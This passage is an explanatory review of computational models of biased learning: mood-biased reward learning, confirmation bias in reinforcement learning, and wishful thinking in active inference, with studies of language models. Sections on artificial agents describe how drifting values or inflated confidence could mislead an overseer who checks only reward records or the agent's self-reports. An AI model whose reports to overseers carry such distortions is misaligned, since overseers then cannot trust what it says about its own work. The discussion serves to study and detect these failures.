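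The swings need a surprise to start them, since a learner that already expects exactly 10 and is in a neutral mood will keep that expectation and mood. They also can't grow forever, because mood stays between −1 and 1. With *f* at 1.5, a reward of 10 always registers as between 6.7 and 15.

The mood-biased learner can settle only on the correct value, but above the boundary it never settles, however many times it receives the same reward. By contrast, an agent that overweights welcome evidence becomes more and more certain of one wrong value.

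### The wheel of fortune experiment

To test whether people have such a bias, Eldar and Niv had 56 people play games with slot machines that paid 25 cents or nothing. Each game had three new machines, which paid out 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and players had to learn by trial and error which was best. Between the first and second games, the players watched a wheel of fortune spin for 42 seconds. The researchers had rigged it so that half the players won $7 and half lost $7.

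During the second game, winners reported feeling 0.38 points better on a scale from −5 to 5, and losers reported feeling 0.97 points worse. The difference had mostly faded by the third game. Players' pupils widened by about 4% after the draw whether they had won or lost, which suggests that both outcomes raised arousal.

At the end, players chose between machines from different games that had paid out equally often. They didn't see the results of these choices, so they had to rely on what they had learned earlier. Players also filled out a questionnaire on hypomanic personality. High scores are associated with frequent good and bad moods and a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Among high scorers, those who had won at the wheel preferred machines they had encountered after the win, while those who had lost preferred machines they had encountered before the loss. Among low scorers, the wheel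 made no difference.

Players also estimated how often each machine paid out, and the wheel did not bias these estimates. High scorers seem to have remembered accurately how often they had won but valued the wins differently. This fits the model, in which mood changes how large a reward seems but not how often it comes.

Brain scans of 25 of the players showed a similar pattern in the striatum, a region whose activity reflects reward prediction errors. After a win at the wheel, players with higher questionnaire scores had stronger responses to slot-machine rewards, and after a loss they had weaker ones. The wheel had no such effect on the brain's response when the machines appeared on screen, so general alertness is an unlikely explanation.

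Eldar and Niv then fitted the model to each player's choices. Players with higher questionnaire scores tended to have a higher *f*, but the correlation was modest (0.30). A high *f* alone doesn't show that someone's mood would swing, because the boundary also depends on the rates and the scale of the rewards. Simulations with values estimated from the players did produce swings, but nobody observed swings in the players themselves. The experiment contained only one large surprise, and Eldar and Niv acknowledge that a proper test would need many in a row.

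The evidence for biased choices is fairly weak too. The researchers found the effect in two separate groups, of 30 and 26 people, but each result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). Mood also might not cause the effect. As Eldar and Niv point out, a surprise could independently change how people feel and how they perceive the next reward, which would produce the same swings in learned value.

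### Later tests

Surprises change mood, and mood in turn changes how rewards register. Researchers have tested the first effect much more thoroughly than the second. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a gambling study, repeated with 18,420 smartphone users, in which people's happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on their total earnings. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) also found, in several gambling datasets, that prediction errors affected mood more than expectations did. This may not hold for everyone. In *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* (2026), the model that best fitted the moods of patients with suicidal thoughts and behaviour used the rewards themselves instead of prediction errors.

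Evidence on the second half is thinner, and there seems to be no published direct replication of the wheel of fortune experiment. *Misperceiving Momentum* (Moningka and Mason, 2024) is the closest test. It reanalysed brain scans of 21 people with bipolar disorder and 21 without it. The participants had bet on a roulette wheel with known odds. Moningka and Mason used Eldar and Niv's model to calculate what the prediction errors would be if recent results biased perceived rewards, and checked whether activity in the striatum followed them.

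It did in the bipolar group but not in the comparison group. However, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.075), so the result does not clearly support the theory. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.15. Moningka and Mason had also predicted that the striatum would be more strongly coupled to the insula, a region linked to mood, in people with bipolar disorder, but they found weaker coupling. Since players already knew the odds, the study couldn't show whether a biased reward leads to a biased expectation.

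*Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (Vinckier and colleagues, 2018) gives some further support from a study of choices. The researchers changed people's moods by giving them easier or harder questions and more or less positive feedback. According to Moningka and Mason's summary, mood then biased how people valued possible gains and losses.

*What is in the feedback?* (2015) found that people made sad for the experiment learned a task with uncertain feedback as well as people in happy or neutral moods. This doesn't necessarily contradict the model. If a steady bad mood shrinks every reward by a fifth, the best option still looks best. The bias should show up mainly when someone compares things they learned about in different moods, which is why Eldar and Niv had players choose between machines from different games.

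### Why a learner might benefit from mood

Eldar and colleagues argue that the same bias can speed up learning. Their example is an animal learning how much fruit to expect from each of many trees. When better weather makes all the trees bear more fruit, a standard learner has to discover the change one tree at a time. An animal with moods gets several good surprises in a row, its mood improves, and it raises its expectations faster for the trees it visits next. Mood thus lets the animal use what it found at some trees to learn about others, without working out what the trees have in common.

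Mood can also help when rewards follow a trend. If fruit has become more plentiful each day, it will probably be more plentiful tomorrow. Eldar and colleagues call such a trend momentum and propose that mood represents it. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) notes that mood in such models approaches the rate at which available reward is changing.

Their equations add mood to the reward instead of multiplying the two:

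- m = m + η′((r − v) − m)
- v = v + η(f·m + r − v)

The rates η′ and η play the same roles as η_h and η_v. Mood is now a bonus, so it has no effect when *f* is 0. Suppose the reward rises by 1 each round and η is 0.1. Without mood, each correction is a tenth of the error, so the expectation ends up trailing the reward by 10, where the correction equals the rise of 1. When *f* is 1, mood settles at the size of the error and doubles each correction, so the expectation trails by only 5.

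*A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (Bennett, Davidson and Niv, 2022) extends this idea to learning how to act. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action in the same situation. The paper treats mood as a running total of recent advantages, in which older ones gradually fade. An agent can use this total to keep adjusting its behaviour in a direction that has been working. Engineers use a similar method, called momentum, to train neural networks faster when individual updates are noisy.

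These benefits depend on recent surprises predicting future rewards, either because several sources of reward rise and fall together or because rewards follow a trend. When surprises don't predict future rewards, mood leads to error. A win on the wheel of fortune doesn't predict how well the next slot machine pays out, so a player who values that machine more highly because of the win is responding to a trend that doesn't exist. If the world is stable, the learner also counts the same evidence twice, because the surprise that lifted its mood has already raised its expectation.

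Even a useful mood should end once expectations match outcomes. Eldar and colleagues suggest that a bad mood that is too intense or lasts too long makes outcomes seem worse, which causes more disappointment and deepens the mood. They think this cycle could contribute to depression, and that alternating cycles could produce the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

The additive equations from 2016 don't produce endless swings when the reward is constant, at least with small learning rates and moderate values of *f*. The expectation may overshoot, but it settles. In these equations, mood follows the actual reward minus the expectation. In Eldar and Niv's 2015 model, it follows the perceived reward minus the expectation, so a good mood creates some of the good surprises that sustain it. Adding the effect of mood instead of multiplying it doesn't explain the difference, since the 2015 model still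 swung when Eldar and Niv made the effect additive.

### An artificial agent with a mood

A designer might give an artificial agent a mood variable so that it adapts faster when conditions change. If the variable works as in the 2015 model, the agent's learned values can drift while its reward function stays unchanged. An overseer who inspected the reward function and the record of rewards would see a reward of 10 every time, even while the agent expected 12 or 8.

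The drift can change what the agent does. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10, action B gives 11, and *f* is 1.5. If the agent learns about A at a mood of +0.5 and about B in a neutral mood, it values A at 12.2 and B at 11, and chooses the worse action. This mistake may correct itself, since the agent keeps choosing A and will get less than it expects once its mood returns to normal. If the agent instead learns about A in a neutral mood and about B at a mood of −0.5, it values A at 10 and B at about 9, so it again chooses A. But this time A gives the reward the agent expects, and unless it sometimes tries other actions, it never returns to B to find out that B is better. The error can therefore remain even after the agent's mood settles.

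Neither mistake is self-deception, even in the weak sense, because the agent has no motive for valuing A over B and its mood can raise or lower a value. The players' behavior in the wheel of fortune experiment only slightly resembles strong self-deception. They chose according to distorted values while giving unbiased estimates of how often each machine paid, but nothing suggests that they had a motive to keep the values and estimates separate, and valuing a win more highly in a good mood is not a false belief about how often one wins.

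An overseer might still be misled in a similar way if they asked the agent how often each action had paid off, got accurate answers, and concluded that its learning was sound. They would also need to check the learned values and the mood in which the agent learned each one. With a record of its mood and the value of *f*, they could divide each perceived reward by f^m to recover the actual reward and recompute what the agent should have learned. A designer could also make mood follow the actual reward, as in the 2016 equations, so that a good mood no longer causes the good surprises that sustain it. That would make endless mood swings less likely, but it wouldn't stop the agent from undervaluing an action it tried in a bad mood.

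## Learners that give more weight to confirming outcomes

In Eldar and Niv's model, mood makes every reward seem larger or smaller. A learner can also register each reward correctly and still go wrong, because it learns more from some rewards than from others. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) found that people choosing between two options learn most from outcomes that suggest they chose well. The internal state here is the agent's current preference, which determines which outcomes count as confirmation. What the agent learns from those outcomes then shapes its next preference.

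### The learning rule

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines, round after round. Each machine pays 1 or 0, and the agent sees what both of them paid. For each machine it keeps a value V, the payout it expects, which it corrects after every round:

V = V + rate × (payout − V)

An unbiased agent uses one rate throughout. The biased agent uses a higher rate, *a*, for outcomes that confirm its choice and a lower rate, *b*, for outcomes that count against it:

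| | Machine pays 1 | Machine pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine the agent chose | *a* | *b* |
| Machine it passed over | *b* | *a* |

This differs from plain optimism, which would give the higher rate to good payouts on both machines. Here the agent gives the lower rate to good payouts on the machine it didn't choose, which suggest that it should have chosen differently.

### How a false belief can hold steady

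Payouts are random, so the values never stop moving, but each has a level at which the upward and downward corrections balance. Say the chosen machine pays 1 with probability *p*. A payout of 1 raises its value by a(1 − V), and a payout of 0 lowers it by bV. On average the value stays put when

p × a(1 − V) = (1 − p) × bV

Solving for V gives the resting value:

V = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When *a* equals *b*, this is just *p*, the correct answer. For the machine the agent passed over, *a* and *b* swap places.

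Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1, and the machines pay out 40% and 60% of the time. If early luck has committed the agent to the worse machine, its value for that machine settles around 0.12/(0.12 + 0.06), or 0.67, and its value for the better machine settles around 0.06/(0.06 + 0.12), or 0.33. The agent sees every payout from both machines and still ranks the worse one higher. More rounds of the same kind don't help, because at these values the corrections cancel out.

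In the learner's estimates, the bias multiplies the chosen machine's odds of paying by a/b and divides the other machine's odds by the same number. Here a/b is 3, so the worse machine's odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1 and the better machine's fall from 3:2 to 1:2.

A false belief can sustain itself only if the bias is strong enough to reverse the ranking. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, worked out the boundary for an agent that always picks the machine it values more:

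a/b > √(odds of the better machine / odds of the worse machine)

For machines that pay 60% and 40% of the time, the boundary is 1.5. For machines that pay 75% and 25% of the time, it is 3, because it takes more bias to hide a larger real difference.

Chance can still correct the mistaken belief. In 36% of rounds, the worse machine pays nothing and the better one pays. Three such rounds in a row move the worse machine's value from its resting level of 0.67 to 0.49, and the better machine's from 0.33 to 0.51. The agent then switches, and the bias starts to favour the better machine. Any given three rounds have about a 5% chance of going this way, so an agent with these rates usually won't stay wrong for long. The correct belief is much harder to overturn. Its resting values are 0.82 for the better machine and 0.18 for the worse one. Overturning it in the same way takes five rounds in a row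 in which the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

Designers often choose low learning rates to keep random payouts from distorting an agent's estimates, but here slower learning makes the error last longer. Rates of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same resting values, but it would now take 29 unlucky rounds in a row to reverse the ranking, or a longer stretch with an unusually high number of them. In one simulation by Lefebvre and colleagues, with a disconfirming rate of 0.01, the agent held the false belief for about 500 rounds before chance corrected it.

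### The experiments on people

Palminteri and colleagues ran two experiments with 20 people each. Participants made 192 choices between pairs of symbols, each of which won or lost them a point. In the first experiment they saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and they learned more from wins than from losses. Either optimism or confirmation bias could explain this. In the second experiment they also saw the result of the other symbol, and they learned more from its losses, which confirmed that they had chosen well. A model with two learning rates, one for confirming results and one for disconfirming results, explained their choices better than a model with four separate rates.

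The strength of the bias varied a lot between participants. In the second experiment, the difference between the confirming and disconfirming rates, divided by their sum, averaged 0.36 (a ratio of roughly 2:1) in the less biased half of participants and 0.72 (roughly 6:1) in the more biased half. Lefebvre and colleagues also cite Tarantola and colleagues (2021), who estimated a confirming rate of about 0.15 and a disconfirming rate of about 0.05, the same 3:1 ratio as in the example.

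The more biased participants did as well as the others when the odds stayed fixed. But in some pairs, the two symbols swapped odds halfway through, and after the swap the more biased participants chose correctly less often than the others.

The bias seems to depend on having made the choice. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments comparing free and forced choices, in which the bias appeared only for free choices. Lefebvre and colleagues mention a similar pattern among heart surgeons, who learned more from their own successes than from their own failures but did not learn more from their colleagues' successes.

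The bias can also combine with a distortion of perception. In experiments on pain and mental effort, a cue that leads people to expect more pain can make the same stimulus hurt more. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* explains that this distortion alone only slows learning, and people should eventually discover that the cue predicts nothing. If they also learn less from experiences that contradict the cue, the false expectation may persist indefinitely and can even grow.

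Palminteri and colleagues speculate that discounting one's mistakes protects self-esteem. If so, the bias has a motive, and a person who ends up preferring the worse symbol because of it may be self-deceived in the weak sense. An artificial agent with the same two learning rates need not have any such motive. It favours whichever machine it has chosen, and would favour the other just as strongly if early outcomes had been different. The learning rule also stores no accurate record alongside the biased values, so the bias does not resemble strong self-deception.

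### Could it just be habit?

Some people tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome. Researchers call this perseverance or perseveration, and it can look like confirmation bias. Someone who loses on a symbol and chooses it again may have learned little from the loss, or may have learned from it fully and repeated the choice out of habit. If the fitted model has no term for habit, the repetition will show up as a low learning rate for losses. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, proposed a hybrid model that includes both habit and separate learning rates for gains and losses.

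In 2017, Palminteri and colleagues tested a model with perseveration, the habit of repeating past choices, and it fitted worse than the model with two learning rates. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* later let this habit build up over several choices. This shrank the estimated bias significantly, but some bias remained when the researchers pooled the experiments. The remaining bias may still come from habit, because *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* shows that such methods can find a bias in simulated agents that have only habits. Its stricter test, applied to ten published experiments, found that some of the reported biases were fragile and others robust.

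A learner that weights wins and losses equally can also look biased if it averages outcomes correctly. When a machine's payout is stable, the best estimate is the average of all outcomes so far, so each new outcome should change the estimate less than the one before. Early outcomes therefore largely determine the learner's preference, and later ones barely change it. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) finds that this kind of learner and a biased one show the same patterns of behaviour. People probably do have the bias, but the fitted learning rates may exaggerate it.

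### Why a biased learner can earn more

Lefebvre and colleagues simulated agents on 45 pairs of machines, trying every combination of learning rates from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Their agents often made noisy choices, meaning they sometimes picked the machine they valued less. With noise, the biased agents usually earned more. At three increasing levels of noise, the best biased agent earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more than an agent that kept a perfect running average of all payouts. Without noise, it earned about 0.2% less.

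The reason is that noise does the most damage when two values are close together. In these simulations,

chance of picking the machine valued more = 1/(1 + e^(−gap/T))

where the gap is the difference between the two values and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. Take the machines that pay 60% and 40% of the time, with T at 0.3. An unbiased agent learns the correct values, which are 0.2 apart, and picks the better machine 66% of the time. For a biased agent with a 3:1 ratio and small learning rates, the values settle near 0.76 and 0.24, somewhat closer together than in the noiseless case because the agent sometimes picks the other machine. The gap is now about 0.51, and the agent picks the better machine 85% of the time. It earns about 0.57 per round, against 0.53 for the unbiased agent, although both of its values are wrong.

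In this example, this much noise also means that the false belief is no longer stable even on average. An agent that wrongly prefers the worse machine will often pick the better one by accident, and whenever that machine pays, the agent learns from the payout at the higher rate.

Tarantola and colleagues also found that biased agents earned more in simulations built around their own experiment. Lefebvre and colleagues found that wider gaps lead to faster decisions, which can raise earnings per minute even when accuracy falls. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* argues that when an outcome is ambiguous, a learner should use its prior beliefs to interpret it. This defence doesn't apply to the slot machines, because their payouts are clear.

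Training for reward can therefore produce the bias without anyone intending it. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports that artificial agents trained to earn as much as possible across many two-option tasks developed the human pattern, including the reversal for options not chosen. A developer who compared agents only by their earnings might prefer the biased one. That may be fine for someone who only wants good choices, but an overseer who asks the agent how well its chosen plan is likely to work would get an inflated answer, 76% instead of 60% in the example.

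### Where the advantage ends

The advantage of confirmation bias depends on noise in the agent's choices. When agents always picked the machine they valued more, no biased combination of learning rates earned significantly more than the best unbiased one. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noise could do equally well. People may be unable to choose less noisily, but the designer of an artificial agent can often reduce the noise by lowering the temperature.

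The right amount of bias also depends on the task. The best ratio in the noisy simulations rose from 3:1 to 7:1 as noise increased, and an agent rarely knows in advance which ratio it needs. With machines that paid 65% and 35% of the time, agents with learning rates of 0.35 and 0.15 chose the better machine more often than unbiased agents. At 0.45 and 0.05, some agents got stuck on the worse machine, which lowered the average. When *b* is zero, the formula gives the chosen machine a value of 1 however rarely it pays. A 3:1 ratio, which Tarantola and colleagues estimated in people, reduces earnings when the agent chooses accurately and the odds change over time.

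Another limit applies when the agent sees only the outcomes of its own choices. It can't overweight losses on the machine it didn't choose, so the rule reduces to optimism, giving wins more weight than losses. Optimism widens the gap between the values of two poor machines but narrows the gap between two good ones, because no value can exceed 1. If the agent tries both machines often enough and weights wins three times as heavily as losses, it learns values of 0.25 and 0.56 for machines with payout rates of 10% and 30%. For payout rates of 70% and 90%, it learns values of 0.88 and 0.96, which are much harder to tell apart.

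Other agents can supply the missing information. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) simulated groups of up to 20 agents that saw one another's choices and payouts. If an agent chose one machine and saw another agent lose on the other, it treated that loss as confirmation of its own choice. When biased agents gave confirming outcomes three times as much weight as disconfirming ones, their groups earned more than unbiased groups in most conditions. The exceptions were groups of fewer than four when both machines paid well, and agents on their own when payouts were intermediate. For groups of two and five, the best ratio of the two weights was generally between 2 and 3, though stronger bias did no harm when both machines paid poorly.

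When both machines paid well, pairs of agents with a stronger bias (9:1) ended up choosing the better machine only 69% of the time, compared with 85% for unbiased pairs. The biased pairs often split, with one member doing well and the other badly, even though each saw everything the other did. In groups of five, agents with a 3:1 bias reached 95%, compared with 84% for unbiased agents. More exploration stopped pairs from splitting, but it didn't make small biased groups better than unbiased ones when both machines paid well.

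These simulations suggest that several copies of an AI system may fail to catch one another's mistakes, even when they share evidence, if each copy discounts whatever contradicts its own choice, although larger groups are safer than pairs.

### Tests on language models

Schubert and colleagues gave the slot-machine task to Claude v1.3, an early language model, and fitted learning rates to its choices. The rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones, a stronger asymmetry than in people. The asymmetry reversed for the machine the model had not chosen when the prompt also reported what that machine would have paid, and it disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else.

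The model kept nothing between rounds except the text of the prompt, which listed past choices and payouts. An overseer could therefore read and edit the state that biased its learning. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found something similar with question answering. Language models held on to their first answers more than the evidence warranted, but not when the first answer came from another model. Presenting a model's earlier conclusion as somebody else's might therefore be an easy way to get the model to reassess it more fairly.

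Later results are less clear. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek two options that each paid 25% of the time. At the least random settings, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. A low learning rate, the same for good and bad outcomes, combined with almost noiseless choice was enough to explain this. But the researchers didn't fit a model with separate rates for good and bad outcomes, so the LLMs may still have weighted them differently.

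Wang, Ward and Zhang did fit two rates in a second study, *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026). They told three newer models that the better option might change during the game. The table gives results for the version in which the changes followed a fixed cycle, with human data for comparison.

| | Rate for gains | Rate for losses | Switches after a loss | Rounds stuck on the old option after a change |
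|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 4% | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 24% | 7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 24% | 7 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 50% | 3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 barely learned from losses. Gemini-3-Flash looks unbiased here, but when the researchers fitted equations in which a win on one option also lowers the value of the other, its learning rates were 0.37 for gains and 0.14 for losses. Whether a model appears biased can therefore depend on which equations the researchers fit, as it does with people. It is also hard to infer bias from earnings. When the changes were unpredictable, Gemini-3-Flash won 136 rounds, about as many as people did (137), even though it kept choosing the old option for ten rounds after a change.

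Other studies found the opposite bias. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), language-model agents reacted too little to signals that agreed with their prior beliefs and too much to signals that contradicted them. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they searched for the best experimental conditions. The models overreacted to their first results, which overwrote most of their prior beliefs, and the researchers ruled out entrenchment. These models had proposed the experiments themselves, so making the choice doesn't always produce a bias toward confirming outcomes. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, the models that estimated patients' risks gave more weight to bad news instead.

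A model that weighs evidence fairly can still collect it in a biased way. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models try to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and being told whether each one fit. The models often proposed triples that fit their current guess, when a triple that broke the guess might have exposed a mistake. This sampling bias can occur without any wish to avoid unwelcome evidence. Instructions adapted from ones designed for people raised the share of rules the models discovered from 42% to 56%.

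## Agents whose preferences are written as predictions

The learners with moods and confirmation bias store rewards and expectations separately, even when one distorts the other. In active inference, an agent's wish for a cup of tea is a prediction of holding one, so the agent might confuse what it wants with what it expects and believe it already has the cup.

### How a prediction can act as a goal

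An agent that only tried to predict its observations would seek out predictable surroundings. Critics call this the dark room problem, because a dark room is very easy to predict. To give the agent a goal, the designer adds a distribution over the outcomes it "expects" to reach, such as 85% on holding a cup and 15% on an empty hand. These figures set how strongly the agent favours plans that lead to holding the cup, and aren't a forecast of whether it will succeed.

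Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, set out the two formulas that such an agent uses. In perception, it looks for the belief with the lowest variational free energy:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − average of log P(o | s)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *o* is the observation, P(s) is the agent's earlier belief about the state and Q(s) is its new belief. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hyland and Albarracin also use to measure the distance between beliefs, and the average is over Q(s). The first term, complexity, penalises the agent for moving far from its earlier belief. The second, accuracy, rewards it for explaining the observation.

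Suppose the agent starts at even odds on holding the cup, then gets a dim glimpse of its hand that is twice as likely if the hand is empty (2/3 against 1/3). F is 0.75 if the agent's belief that it is holding the cup stays at 50%, 0.69 if it moves to 33%, and 0.84 if it moves to 10%. F is lowest at 33%, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The calculation does not use the agent's preference for tea.

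It appears when the agent compares plans. Each plan has an expected free energy:

G(plan) = D[Q(s | plan) ‖ C(s)] + average of H[P(o | s)]

C(s) is the preferred distribution, the 85% and 15% above. The first term is the risk, which measures how far the states the agent predicts under the plan are from the states it prefers. The second term is the ambiguity, where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A plan therefore scores badly if it leads to states in which observations reveal little. Switching on a light in a dark room, for example, lowers ambiguity. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G), so plans with the lowest G are the most likely.

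Suppose the agent can either reach for the cup or rest. It ends up holding the cup 90% of the time if it reaches and 10% of the time if it rests. The risk is 0.01 for reaching and 1.40 for resting. If the agent sees equally well either way, the ambiguity is the same for both plans and cancels out. The agent then assigns a probability of 80% to reaching and 20% to resting.

### The picture of the cup

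When Filan objected that a picture of the cup could satisfy the prediction too, Kulveit replied that a convincing enough picture rarely exists. A static photograph doesn't fit the rest of what a person knows about the scene, so it wouldn't fool them. But he conceded that a better illusion might, and cited the rubber hand experiments. An experimenter hides a person's hand, puts a rubber one in view, and strokes both at the same time. People begin to treat the rubber hand as their own, and react if someone attacks it with a knife. Kulveit suggested that people might fall for illusions more often if good ones were easy to make.

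Filan objected that someone who sees a knife coming at the rubber hand tries to pull their hand away instead of looking at a different hand, which would also change what they see. He thought eyes and muscles must handle prediction errors differently. Kulveit agreed, but placed the difference at the edge of the body instead of deep in the brain. He asked Filan to imagine muscles that could only report their position, like any other sense organ, and then to imagine that they could also contract a little. A muscle that is at 0.6 and receives a prediction of 0.75 can tighten until it reaches 0.75, whereas a light-sensitive cell in the eye can only send back the error.

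This explains how a prediction could move an arm, but not why the agent would reach for the cup instead of looking at the photograph, because people use muscles to turn their eyes too. The formula for expected free energy gives a better answer when we add looking at the photograph as a third plan and assume that the agent sees clearly. If the agent's preference covers only what it sees, the photograph always supplies the preferred sight, and the agent assigns a probability of 47% to reaching, 41% to looking at the photograph and 12% to resting. If its preference covers the state of its hand, the probability of looking at the photograph falls to 11%, because doing so leaves the hand empty. Da Costa and colleagues allow designers to write preferences either way. The choice affects whether the agent has an incentive to fake its observations, though a preference about states helps only if the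 agent's model distinguishes a photograph from a cup.

### How the preference can reach a belief

Kulveit also told Filan that this architecture should produce some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend might mistake strangers' faces for the friend's. Kulveit suspects that people have trouble separating their wishes from their expectations, and that this explains many of the biases that psychologists list separately.

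The cup example shows how this could happen. The agent has a prediction for each plan, but it also needs one overall belief about whether its hand is holding the cup. In Da Costa and colleagues' scheme, it averages the predictions, weighted by how probable it thinks each plan is. This gives a probability of 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). An agent with no preference between the plans would get 0.50.

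The higher figure is not necessarily a mistake. An agent that goes on to reach will hold the cup 90% of the time, so 0.74 is, if anything, too low. But if a fault makes the agent reach half the time and rest half the time, whatever it intended, and it has no record of which it did, the correct figure is 0.50, so 0.74 is wishful. The table shows what happens when this agent then receives evidence that its hand is empty.

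| Evidence against holding the cup | Neutral agent (correct) | Agent that wants the cup | Same agent, if evidence can't change its plan probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2:1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 9:1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

After 2:1 evidence that it isn't holding the cup, the agent still thinks it probably is. It weighs the evidence correctly, and its error comes from starting with odds of about 2.8:1 in favour instead of even odds. After 9:1 evidence, it thinks it probably isn't holding the cup.

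The last two columns differ because they use different versions of the theory. In the simplest version, G alone sets the probability of each plan. In fuller versions, an observation that fits a plan badly also makes the plan less probable. The 2:1 evidence then lowers the agent's confidence that it reached, from 80% to 70%, so the wish biases its perception less.

### Keeping preferences apart from beliefs

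The main reply to Kulveit is that standard active inference does not let preferences affect how the agent interprets evidence. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two theories that often share a name. In the older theory, the agent holds on to optimistic predictions, such as that its stomach is full, and acts because they keep turning out false. This agent has to misjudge its surroundings to act. In the newer theory, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent ranks plans by expected free energy.

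The newer agent stores its knowledge in separate tables. Table A holds the probability of each observation in each state, table B describes how states change under each plan, and table C holds the preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives somewhere entirely blue. It learns from experience to expect blue, which changes table A, but it still prefers red because table C stays the same. They conclude that it has distinct beliefs and desires, as David Hume's theory of motivation requires.

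Recent work follows this design. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) uses table C only to score predicted outcomes, and *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) gives the agent one model for prediction and another for preference. An agent built this way reads each piece of evidence correctly, so enough good evidence should outweigh the wish. In the cup example, the wish shifts the agent's estimate about as much as one and a half observations of 2:1 strength. Six such observations against the cup bring the estimate down to about 4%.

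The reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't rule out the 0.74. The agent averages its predictions using the probabilities of the plans, and table C affects those probabilities. The preference therefore affects the overall belief even though tables A and B don't contain it.

An older formulation let preferences in more directly. In *The anatomy of choice*, published in 2013, the agent adds three terms to work out how plausible a state is:

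log belief in a state = log fit to the observation + log fit to the previous state + γ × value of the state

A constant then makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of a state measures how well the agent could reach its goals from there, and γ is the agent's confidence in its plans. The paper calls the third term an "optimism bias". If one state's value is 0.2 higher than another's, this term multiplies the odds of the first state over the second by 1.5 when γ is 2, and by 5 when γ is 8, the maximum in the paper's simulations.

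γ is an internal state variable in the full sense because the agent's beliefs also change it. Believing that the goal is within reach raises γ, which biases perception further toward states from which the goal is reachable. The paper acknowledges that too high a γ would cause false perceptions, and compares the result to psychosis. Setting γ to zero would remove the bias, but the agent would then have no reason to choose one action over another. The paper's simulated game couldn't show the bias because each observation revealed the state exactly.

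A designer can also put optimism into table A. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy, 2025) models optimism as a precise link between states and observations, skewed towards good outcomes, and simulates how bad experiences during development might remove this bias. For an agent like this, the reply that the tables are separate fails, because the agent misreads the evidence as it comes in.

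### When wishes leak

In the newer theory, the leak depends on weak evidence and on beliefs averaged over intended actions. If the agent knows that it rested, it has no reason to average, so it starts from 10% however much it likes tea. *The anatomy of choice* assumes that agents know their past actions. A designer could ensure this by having the agent record what its motors did and base its beliefs on the record. Anything that weakens the evidence, such as a bodily state that lowers the precision of vision, gives the wish more influence.

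The experiments on wishful seeing don't fit this kind of leak well. People who hoped for a face or a scene leaned toward the category they wanted, even though no plan of theirs could make either one more likely. The 2013 formulation would predict this bias, because it favours valuable states whether or not the agent's own actions produced them. The newer theory could also predict it if deciding what to believe counts as an action.

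In *Everything is connected*, Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) built a simulation in which it does. Their agent chose between a blue and a green card 250 times, each time with advice from someone who might not be trustworthy, and also chose whether to trust the adviser. In the agent's model, choosing to trust the adviser made the adviser trustworthy and choosing not to made the adviser untrustworthy, though in reality the choice had no such effect. Its belief about the adviser therefore followed its belief about its own decision. This is the cup example with the 90% and 10% replaced by 100% and 0%.

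The agent could develop delusions when it had moderately weak confidence in its senses and strong confidence in the states its actions implied. Adams and colleagues define delusions as false beliefs held with great certainty despite contrary evidence. Habit contributed, because each decision to trust or distrust made the agent more likely to repeat it. Mood also contributed, because in some versions of the simulation distrust tended to make the agent angry, and an agent in a negative mood expected to be aroused, which favoured distrust. No single change was both necessary and sufficient for delusions. Adams and colleagues simulated antipsychotic drugs by reducing the agent's confidence in its actions, which could free it from a delusion.

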